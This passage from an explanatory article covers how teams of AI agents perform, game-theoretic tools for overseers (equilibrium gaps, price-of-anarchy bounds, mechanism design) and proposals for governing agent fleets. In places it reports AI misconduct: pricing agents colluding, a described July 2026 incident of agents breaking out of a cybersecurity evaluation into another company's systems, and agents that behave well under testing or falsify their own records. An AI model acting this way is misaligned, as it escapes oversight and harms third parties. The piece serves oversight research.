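For the computing budget and the code queue, the percentages are the value of the finished work relative to the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In the fourth setting, a group order or booking, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

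None of these benchmarks is a Nash equilibrium. For the computing budget, the researchers found the best plan by checking every combination of jobs. A team can fall short of that plan because its agents aren't in equilibrium, or because they are in an equilibrium that wastes resources. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) from a budget of 100 million. Each agent might do best for its user by claiming tokens early, even if more valuable jobs then went unfinished.

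The records suggest simpler problems, however. With four agents sharing the budget, 66 per cent of the Sonnet 5 agents ever took an action. With sixteen, only 10 per cent did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent. An agent that does nothing is unlikely to be doing the best it can for its user. (The larger teams also had different scenarios, so team size may not account for the whole drop.)

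Timing was a problem in the group orders. In at least 94 per cent of completed runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read the message before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The teams then honoured the request in 73 per cent of runs with Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Sonnet 5. When the researchers reran the cases unchanged, the rates were 46 and 30 per cent.

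The clinic provides the strongest evidence that the teams weren't facing a hard computation. The researchers told the agents not to refer urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5. The instructions didn't include a solution to the scheduling problem, so the agents must already have been able to solve most of it. The teams also did better than the single agent, but that comparison is unfair because the single agent didn't get the new instructions.

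### Groups that share a goal

Adding agents can make a group less accurate even when the agents' interests don't conflict. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and asked which country it belonged to. Pairs of agents then exchanged guesses over many rounds. With agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the average share of correct final answers was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger groups of up to 128. Pavlova told Thomson Reuters that they had expected accuracy to level off.

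The groups failed in different ways depending on their size. Small groups sometimes agreed on the wrong country. Large groups did so less often, but they split into camps more often, for example one for France and one for Peru.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the camps with a model in which some pieces point clearly to the right country, some point clearly to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with clear pieces keep their view, and the others copy what they hear. In one example, 29 per cent of pieces point to the right country and 16 per cent to the rival. About half of groups of four then have no firm supporter of the rival, but only 6 per cent of groups of sixteen do. Once both camps have firm supporters, neither can fully win over the other.

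The researchers chose these values to match the pattern in their results, so the match isn't independent evidence for the model. The camps explain only part of the fall in accuracy. To explain all of it, the model also has to account for the evidence favouring the rival more strongly in some runs than in others.

The flag game has no payoffs, so it has no Nash equilibrium to compare with. Even if each agent earned a payoff of 1 for a correct final answer, that payoff wouldn't depend on the others' answers. An agent would only need to judge the evidence well, so the difficulty of computing equilibria can't explain the decline.

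Anthropic found a similar gap between individuals and groups. It divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85 per cent of 400 runs, and groups of other Claude models in 17 to 36 per cent. For most of these models, testing a single agent would therefore have been badly misleading about how groups perform.

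Groups of AI agents can do better or worse than a single agent, depending on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports on 180 experiments in which the effect of using several agents ranged from an 81 per cent gain in performance to a 70 per cent loss.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiments differ in what they compared behaviour with and in how hard an equilibrium would be to find.

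| Experiment | Agents | Compared with a known equilibrium? | Difficulty of finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing, Fish and colleagues | 2 | Yes, for one round | Easy for one round |
| Pricing, Keppo and colleagues | 2 to 5 | Yes, for one round | Easy for one round |
| Pricing, Anthropic | 3 to 8 | No | Easy for one round if the products are identical |
| Shared resources, Paliskara and colleagues | 4 to 52 | No | Unknown |
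| Flag guessing, Pavlova and Tanaka | 4 to 128 | No | Not applicable, as there are no payoffs |

Even an experiment with a known equilibrium can provide little evidence about how hard equilibria are to compute. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes a game in which 36 language models choose red or blue and see only their neighbours' choices. Each model earns £0.20 if all 36 choose its preferred colour, £0.15 if all choose the other, and nothing otherwise.

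If this game is treated as a single round, all but 72 of its 69 billion combinations of choices are equilibria. The exceptions are those with exactly one dissenter. If at least two agents are on each side, no agent can bring about agreement by switching alone, so none can gain. Agents that failed to agree would therefore almost always be in an equilibrium, and one that is very easy to find.

A better test would vary how hard an equilibrium is to compute and keep everything else the same. Researchers could build pairs of networks with the same number of agents, two actions per agent and three neighbours each. In the easy network, every pair of neighbours would play a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, so a linear program could find an equilibrium quickly. In the hard network, the payoffs would come from the gadgets used to prove PPAD-completeness, arranged to encode a problem that the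 best available solvers can't solve within a set time. Agents have to randomise in both networks, so language models being bad at randomising couldn't alone explain a difference between them.

The same models would play both games many times. The researchers would then estimate each agent's strategy and compute its unilateral gain. This takes little computation because an agent's payoffs depend only on its own action and those of three neighbours, so there are only 16 combinations of actions to consider. If computational difficulty keeps agents from equilibrium, the gains should be small in the easy network and large in the hard one. If the agents ignore messages, fail to act or all make the same choice, the gains should be large in both.

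The researchers could also tell the agents an equilibrium at the start. They could find one even for the hard network if they built its puzzle around a secret, such as the prime factors that provide a shortcut through repeated squaring. If the agents' gains then became small in the hard network, the agents had lacked only the equilibrium. If the gains stayed large, something else was also wrong.

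Theory already suggests that agents won't reliably reach equilibrium in a large enough hard network. The easy network is more informative because computational difficulty couldn't explain a failure there. But neither network resembles a clinic or a shared budget, so comparing them wouldn't show how often real tasks are hard.

For real tasks, researchers could use the method of Fish and colleagues, resetting a run to an earlier point and changing one agent's strategy while the others keep theirs. If that agent's user then does much better, the group wasn't in equilibrium. Researchers could also give a solver a simplified version of the task. If the solver finds an equilibrium in seconds and the agents still miss large gains, computational difficulty probably isn't the reason.

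The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. Testing ten alternative strategies for each of sixteen agents in one scenario, with 20 runs per strategy, would take 3,200 runs and about 150 billion tokens.

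## Overseeing an outcome without computing the equilibrium

An overseer can often vouch for a group of agents without computing their equilibrium. If the agents are already running, the overseer can measure how much each would gain by behaving differently. Some games also have a proven limit on how bad any stable outcome can be, and an operator who controls the rules can change them to make the outcome easier to predict. These methods give the overseer less information than an equilibrium would.

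### Checking the strategies the agents already use

Suppose 100 agents with ten actions each have settled into fixed strategies. The overseer can check whether they are close to equilibrium as follows:

1. Pick one agent and one of its actions. Run the group with that agent taking that action while the other 99 follow their usual strategies, and record the agent's payoff.
2. Repeat the run many times and average the payoffs.
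3. Do the same for every action of every agent, which gives 1,000 averages.
4. For each agent, work out its current expected payoff by weighting its ten averages by how often it takes each action. Subtract this from the highest of the ten.
5. Report the largest difference.

Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, call an agent's unilateral gain its best-response gap and the largest such gain over all agents the Nash equilibrium gap.

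Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed for each average:

runs = ln(2 × number of averages / allowed chance of error) / (2 × margin²)

To get all 1,000 averages within 0.05 of their true values with 95 per cent confidence, the overseer needs ln(40,000)/0.005, or about 2,120, runs for each average, which is about 2.1 million runs in total. At a minute per run, they would take four years on one machine or a day and a half on a thousand machines.

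Each gain is then accurate to within 0.1. If the largest measured gain is 0.04, no agent can gain more than 0.14 by switching to another of the ten actions. If it is 0.25, some agent can gain at least 0.15.

The 2.1 million runs are few compared with the 10¹⁰² entries in this game's full payoff table. The number of runs also grows slowly as agents are added, reaching about 4.5 million with 200 agents. It grows faster as the margin narrows, since halving the margin to 0.025 quadruples the runs to about 8.5 million.

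The check takes much less work if the payoffs follow a known rule. In the server game, the overseer can use one sample of everyone's choices to calculate the payoff each agent would have received on either server. The same 2,120 samples therefore work for every agent and every action.

The largest gain can also be misleading on its own, because it reflects only the worst-adapted agent. Anagnostides and Sandholm use a weaker standard that requires only a given share of the agents to play close to a best response. An overseer could report that 97 of the 100 agents can gain at most 0.05 and then examine the other three.

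### What a pass leaves open

The check covers only the actions on the list. An agent that acts over many steps needs a strategy that specifies an action for every situation, and with ten possible actions in each of twenty situations, there are 10²⁰ strategies. Because the check holds the other agents' strategies fixed, finding the best one is a single-agent planning problem, which standard methods solve quickly if the situations can be listed. Nobody can list every situation a language model might face, so the overseer can instead train or instruct an agent to look for a better strategy, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

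Agents might also gain by changing their actions together. A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of actions. Measuring what both members of every pair would earn from every combination, to the same accuracy, takes about 1.7 billion runs. Testing every larger group quickly becomes impossible, so the overseer would have to choose which groups to test, such as agents that work for the same company or can message each other.

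Passing the test doesn't show that an outcome is good or that it will last. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes with a gain of zero. The coin flips in the server game also pass with a gain of zero, although learning agents drift away from them.

### What past play reveals about deviations

Running a live group 2.1 million times may be impractical, so an overseer might prefer to simulate the agents from records of their past behaviour. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) studied whether programs that learn to copy agents in equilibrium are in equilibrium too. They studied Markov games, in which play moves between states.

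If the original agents visit every state and the copies match how often each action occurs in each state, the copies are in exact equilibrium. But if the original agents never visit some states, copies that match the records perfectly can still be very far from equilibrium.

Suppose two sellers in the pricing model of Keppo and colleagues have both charged 5.5 in every recorded round. If each would respond to a price cut by charging 4 forever, and both value future profits enough, neither gains by cutting. If one would instead keep charging 5.5, its rival could gain 2.25 in every round by dropping to 4. The records are the same in both cases because neither seller has ever cut its price, so an overseer can't tell from them whether a seller would gain by doing so.

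Records that leave out the agents' actions are worse. In a game from Bergerault and colleagues with three states and two agents that receive the same payoffs, the copies visit every state exactly as often as the originals but earn −1 per step, while the originals earn 2/3. A log of how busy each server was could mislead an overseer in the same way if it doesn't record which agent did what.

Real copies are never perfect, so Bergerault and colleagues also asked what an overseer can conclude from the size of the copying error. They proved that it is PPAD-hard to compute the smallest unilateral gain that copies with a given error could have, even for a two-agent game whose payoffs are fully known.

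There is a usable bound when each original agent has a *dominant strategy*, one that is a best response whatever the others do. For *n* agents whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 at each step,

largest gain ≤ 2*n* × copying error / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next step's payoff relative to the current one. The copying error measures how far the copies' action probabilities are from the originals'. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.001, the bound is 0.4 for two agents, compared with a largest conceivable gain of 20. For 100 agents the bound is 20, so it rules out nothing. The copies would have to be twenty times as accurate to bring it down to 1.

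So records can't replace experiments in which an agent does something it hasn't done before. An overseer who can't run these experiments on the live system needs a test environment where the other agents react as they would there.

### Limiting the cost of every stable outcome

It may be possible to prove that no equilibrium is very bad, even when nobody knows which one the agents will reach. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio between the total cost at the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost. A ratio of 1 means every equilibrium is as good as the best plan.

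The lecture *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2016) gives an example in which two agents each send data from one point to another. On the upper route, the first link costs each agent twice the number of agents using it, and the second costs each agent 12. On the lower route, the first link costs each agent 5, and the second costs each agent 5 times the number of agents using it. A free link joins the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one.

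The total cost is lowest when one agent uses each route, at 14 + 10 = 24. In the only equilibrium, both agents start on the upper route, cross the zero-cost link and finish on the lower route. Each agent's cost is then 4 + 10 = 14, for a total of 28. The price of anarchy is 28/24, or 7/6.

Computing this ratio directly would require finding the worst equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in a paper also called *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, describes a way to bound it without finding any. Let *s* be the outcome the agents reach and *s\** the outcome with the lowest total cost. For each agent, work out what it would pay if it alone switched to its action in *s\**. A game is *smooth*, with constants λ and μ, if these hypothetical costs always satisfy

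sum of hypothetical costs ≤ λ × total cost of *s\** + μ × total cost of *s*

whatever *s* is. At an equilibrium, no agent would pay less by switching, so the total cost of *s* is at most the sum of the hypothetical costs. If μ is below 1, rearranging gives

total cost of *s* ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × total cost of *s\**

### The bound of 5/2 for shared resources

In a linear congestion game, a resource with *x* users costs each of them *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are nonnegative. Agents may use several resources at once. The price of anarchy in every such game is at most 5/2, which can be proved by applying a smoothness argument to one resource at a time.

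Suppose a resource has *z* users in outcome *s* and *y* users in the lowest-cost outcome *s\**. Then *y* of the hypothetical switches involve this resource. Each switching agent would find at most *z* + 1 users there, counting itself, so the hypothetical costs on this resource add up to at most *y*(*a*(*z* + 1) + *b*).

The proof now needs an inequality that holds for all whole numbers *y* and *z* from zero up:

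*y*(*z* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*²

If *y* is 0, the left side is 0. If *y* is 1, the right side exceeds the left by (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2)/3, which is never negative when *z* is a whole number. If *y* is 2 or more, the right side exceeds the left by at least (11/12)*y*² − *y*, which is positive.

Multiplying by *a* and adding the fixed costs shows that the hypothetical costs on the resource are at most 5/3 of its total cost in *s\** plus 1/3 of its total cost in *s*. Summing over all resources gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the ratio is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. Some congestion games reach this ratio, so no smaller bound holds for all such games.

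Suppose fifty agents each choose one of ten servers, and an agent's delay equals the number of agents on its server. The lowest total delay is 250, with five agents on each server. If all fifty chose the same server, the total would be 2,500. The bound guarantees that no equilibrium has a total above 625. But the bound is useless for the original game with ten agents and two servers, because it is 125 and the worst possible total is only 100.

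### Why the bound also covers agents that are still learning

The smoothness argument uses the equilibrium only to show that no agent would have done better with one particular fixed action, its action in *s\**. No-regret learning guarantees almost the same thing on average, because an agent's regret compares its results with those of every fixed action. Roughgarden therefore gets nearly the same bound for learners. In linear congestion games it is

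average total cost ≤ 5/2 × lowest total cost + 3/2 × sum of the agents' regrets

where regret is in units of cost per round. If each of the fifty agents has a regret of at most 0.5, the average total cost is at most 662.5. The agents may cycle forever without reaching an equilibrium, and the bound still holds.

An overseer can use this result without knowing how the agents learn. In the server example, records of how many agents used each server in each round show how well every alternative would have performed, so the overseer can compute the regrets directly. If the regrets are small, for whatever reason, the bound applies. But it covers only the average, so a single hour can be much worse.

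The argument also extends to agents that are only roughly in equilibrium. Roughgarden measures this by a factor, so that no agent can make its current cost more than 1 + ε times what it would pay after switching. For linear congestion games and ε below 2, his general formula gives a bound of (5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε). That is about 2.9 for ε = 0.1 and 5 for ε = 0.5. (His worked example prints 5 − 5ε in the numerator, which can't be right because the bound would then improve as the agents got worse.)

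Other proofs may give tighter bounds that don't cover learners. For example, when every agent picks one resource from the same list and costs are linear, the price of anarchy is 4/3 if agents don't randomise. But suppose four agents choose among six resources, each with a cost equal to its number of users. If the agents spread out, each has a cost of 1. Choosing uniformly at random is also an equilibrium, but it gives each agent an average cost of 1.5. The ratio is 3/2, so an overseer who relied on 4/3 would be too optimistic about agents that randomise.

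### Where these bounds stop

The total cost in a smoothness argument normally includes only the agents' own costs. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the standard argument doesn't apply if the cost to society exceeds the sum of the agents' costs in even one outcome, as it would if the agents' traffic also slowed down people outside the game. A later version of the paper gives a more general argument without this restriction.

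Whether an outcome counts as good can depend heavily on whose interests are counted. For example, two sellers whose pricing agents collude to charge 5.5 earn 40.5 together, compared with 36 at the one-round equilibrium, so collusion is an improvement if only the sellers' profits are counted.

Some games have no smoothness bound. Roughgarden gives the example of agents that build network links and incur an infinite penalty if the network becomes disconnected. Switching one agent at a time to the best plan can disconnect the network, so no finite constants give a bound.

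A good bound also doesn't make an equilibrium easy to find. When the agents' payoffs always add up to the same total, every outcome is equally efficient, but finding an equilibrium with three or more agents is still hard in general. However, Anagnostides and Sandholm found that if one can prove by a smoothness argument that outcomes approach full efficiency fast enough as agents are added, certain no-regret learning rules lead to strategies that are close to best responses for almost all agents.

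This result covers some large games in which each agent has very little influence on the others, including simple voting and some auctions. In such games, adding agents makes the outcome easier to predict. The guarantee can leave out a small share of the agents, which may still be many in a large fleet. Ordinary learning rules may also fail where the modified ones succeed.

### Changing the options and the payoffs

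An operator who sets the rules can sometimes remove a bad equilibrium. In Roughgarden's network, closing the free link cuts the total cost from 28 to 24, because each agent then does best by keeping to its own route.

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, apply the same idea to the choice of agents. In their invented example, two companies each deploy an agent to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell of the table gives the first company's payoff, then the second's.

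| Second company's choice | First company uses the strong model | First company uses the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first company always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table.

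The ban slightly lowers the second company's payoff, from 3.90 to 3.85. The platform also needs to know the payoffs to tell whether a ban would help. Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that banning useful tools can hold back innovation or encourage companies to get around the rules.

Suppose two companies must each choose a language format or a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3, and these payoffs are reversed if both choose the structured format. If they choose differently, each gets −2. Both outcomes in which the companies choose the same format are equilibria, so an overseer can't tell which one to expect.

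The operator promises a bonus of 8 to any company that chooses language when the other doesn't. This raises that company's payoff from −2 to 6, so language becomes the better choice for each company whatever the other does. Both choose language, and the operator never pays the bonus. Madmon and Tennenholtz cite a result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that suitable promises can bring about any equilibrium the operator wants without the operator having to pay. However, the companies have to believe the promise, and the operator has to be able to pay if one of them mistakenly doesn't choose language. Some systems have no central authority that could make such a promise.

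### Rules that make each agent's best action obvious

When agents have dominant strategies, they don't have to predict what the others will do, and neither does the overseer. A single-item second-price auction gives each bidder a dominant strategy. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it.

Suppose three agents value a slot on a server at 9, 7 and 4. The first agent wins by bidding 9 and pays 7. A lower bid wouldn't reduce what it pays and might lose it the slot. If the second agent won by bidding more than 9, it would pay 9 for a slot it values at 7.

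This guarantee protects only against agents acting alone. If the first two agents work for the same company, the second can bid nothing, and the price falls from 7 to 4. Selling several items in separate auctions at the same time can remove the dominant strategies. Even then, Roughgarden reports, a smoothness argument shows that the total value at equilibrium is at least half the maximum if winning more items never makes an additional item more valuable to a bidder, and no bidder bids more than the items are worth to it.

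Marwala (2026), in the United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, argues that AI agents undermine rules designed to make honesty the best policy, because agents may behave well in testing and find unexpected strategies later. A strategy that is dominant in the game the designer analysed stays dominant however much the agents learn. But the agents may be playing a different game, in which they meet again in later auctions, exchange messages or have goals the designer didn't know about. Marwala's recommendation of continuous auditing therefore makes sense even for rules that have been proved to make honesty the best policy.

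### Slowing agents down and keeping track of them

Limits on speed or volume can stop agents from overreacting to one another. If 100 agents all start on one of two servers and only one may move per second, they reach an even split after fifty moves, which takes less than a minute. Without the limit, they might all move at once and overload the other server. The limit does cause delay, and the last agent to move spends most of that minute on a crowded server.

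Volume limits help when agents compete by flooding a shared system, as in Anthropic's experiment where agents requested a place in a queue 30 times per second. A limit of one request per second would cut that traffic by 97 per cent without changing the relative chances of equally active agents. But it would also stop an agent with an urgent job from asking more often. A company could get around the limit by running thirty agents, so the operator has to know who runs each one.

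Applying updates one at a time makes it easier to find out why an outcome changed. An operator with twenty updates can restart the fleet and repeat the same test after each one. This takes twenty tests, compared with about a million to test every combination. If the outcome changes after the twelfth update, the operator can go back to the first eleven, a configuration that worked. The test may not show whether the twelfth update was harmful only in combination with an earlier one, such as the fourth.

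The restart matters because agents that have already settled can hide an update's effect, as in the threshold example. Staging also delays improvements. If each update is tested for a day, the last one takes nearly three weeks to arrive, which may be too long for a security fix.

To reconstruct an outcome, an overseer needs each agent's version and instructions, the order of all actions and messages, and what each agent had read before it acted. The overseer can then restart the group from a recorded point, change one agent's action and measure the effect. These records take little storage. A team in *Worse Together* processed about 46 million tokens per scenario, which is less than 200 megabytes at four bytes per token. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the messages may contain personal data or the trade secrets of competing companies.

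Keeping records forever isn't always desirable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that records of past behaviour support cooperation by making it possible to punish agents that break agreements. But long records can concentrate business on a few agents with good histories, and agents might erase or falsify their own records.

### Proposals for governing groups of agents

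*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, divides failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that all rush to the same server may fail a check for whether any agent could gain by changing its strategy alone, but mutual defection and collusive pricing can both pass it. Citing the report, Hadfield and Koh say that few tests measure how AI agents perform in groups.

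*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues (2025), argues that very general capabilities might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one system. It proposes controlled markets, partly or wholly closed off, with audits and records of each agent's reputation. Such a market would have an operator able to enforce the rules described above. But the more closed off the market is, the less useful work its agents can do outside it.

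Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, also want rules for the environment that agents share, because they think making each agent well behaved isn't enough if the environment rewards bad behavior. They compare agents to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home the catch. If this keeps happening, fewer boats will turn back.

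Hadfield and Koh focus on the institutions such rules would need. They propose a system for identifying and registering agents, perhaps with a person or company legally responsible for each one. Agents in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure might also need licences that require special training or limit them to approved platforms.

Liability is hard to establish because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they couldn't have foreseen. An operator might argue that nobody could have computed what its agents would do together. A duty to run specified checks would weaken that defence, since an operator can measure unilateral gains or repeat a test after each update without predicting the equilibrium.

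Marwala goes further in advice to African policymakers. He wants every automated market mechanism at national or continental scale to pass a stress test before deployment, and he wants a named regulator to have the power to withdraw it. The value of such a test would depend on which agents take part, because a mechanism that works with one group may fail with another. Hadfield and Koh warn that financial firms tend to game their stress tests.

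### Whether the EU AI Act covers groups

An essay in Social Europe argues that the EU's AI Act assesses models one by one, much as regulators before the financial crisis examined individual banks and missed risks in the system as a whole. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had communicated through shared infrastructure.

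According to the European Commission, the Act has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. An AI system is a model plus other components, such as an interface, so a company that sells several agents as one product might have to assess them together if the product counts as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that a new law had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

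The Act also has rules for models that pose *systemic risk*, which it links to the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it falls into this group, and its provider must consider how people use it in agents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* reports that the code's second draft listed interactions with other AI models or systems as a source of risk that providers had to consider.

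The European rules therefore do take interaction into account, but the duty falls on the provider of a model, which has to consider interaction as one of that model's risks. The safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of these models, not to AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting expected it to cover about five to fifteen providers.

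This leaves a gap when agents from different companies meet. If 100 companies send agents to the same marketplace, each provider can test its own model, but none knows the other agents' strategies or can rerun the marketplace with one of them changed. The marketplace's operator is better placed to do this, but the Commission's explanation doesn't require the operator to assess the agents as a group.

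The incident that *Social Europe* uses is a weaker example of this gap than it seems. The agents were OpenAI's own and ran in its research environment, so one company could have tested them together. The essay's comparison with banks fits better when no single company controls all the agents. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety.

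### Missing data and complexity

Overseeing agents is difficult partly because data is missing, and on one view this matters more than complexity. Much of the argument for that view comes from Hadfield and Koh, who call the most advanced models "doubly-inscrutable" because nobody fully understands how the models work and outsiders don't know what went into them. Regulators can judge a car or a medicine by testing the finished product, but Hadfield and Koh argue that judging an AI model also requires seeing its training data and methods. Governments and academic researchers would therefore need access to information that companies now keep secret.

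An overseer with access to the agents and their records can measure unilateral gains, compute regret and replay a recorded run with a manageable amount of calculation. Without that access, a faster computer wouldn't help. Missing information can also make a sudden change puzzling even when the underlying game is simple.

But access would solve only the second of Hadfield and Koh's two problems and wouldn't make equilibria easy to find. In a graphical game with fifty agents, for example, an overseer with all 1,600 payoffs could check any proposed set of strategies almost instantly, but no known method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium quickly as such networks grow. Better data is therefore most useful for checking or explaining what agents have already done. Predicting what they will do can remain hard even when the data is complete.
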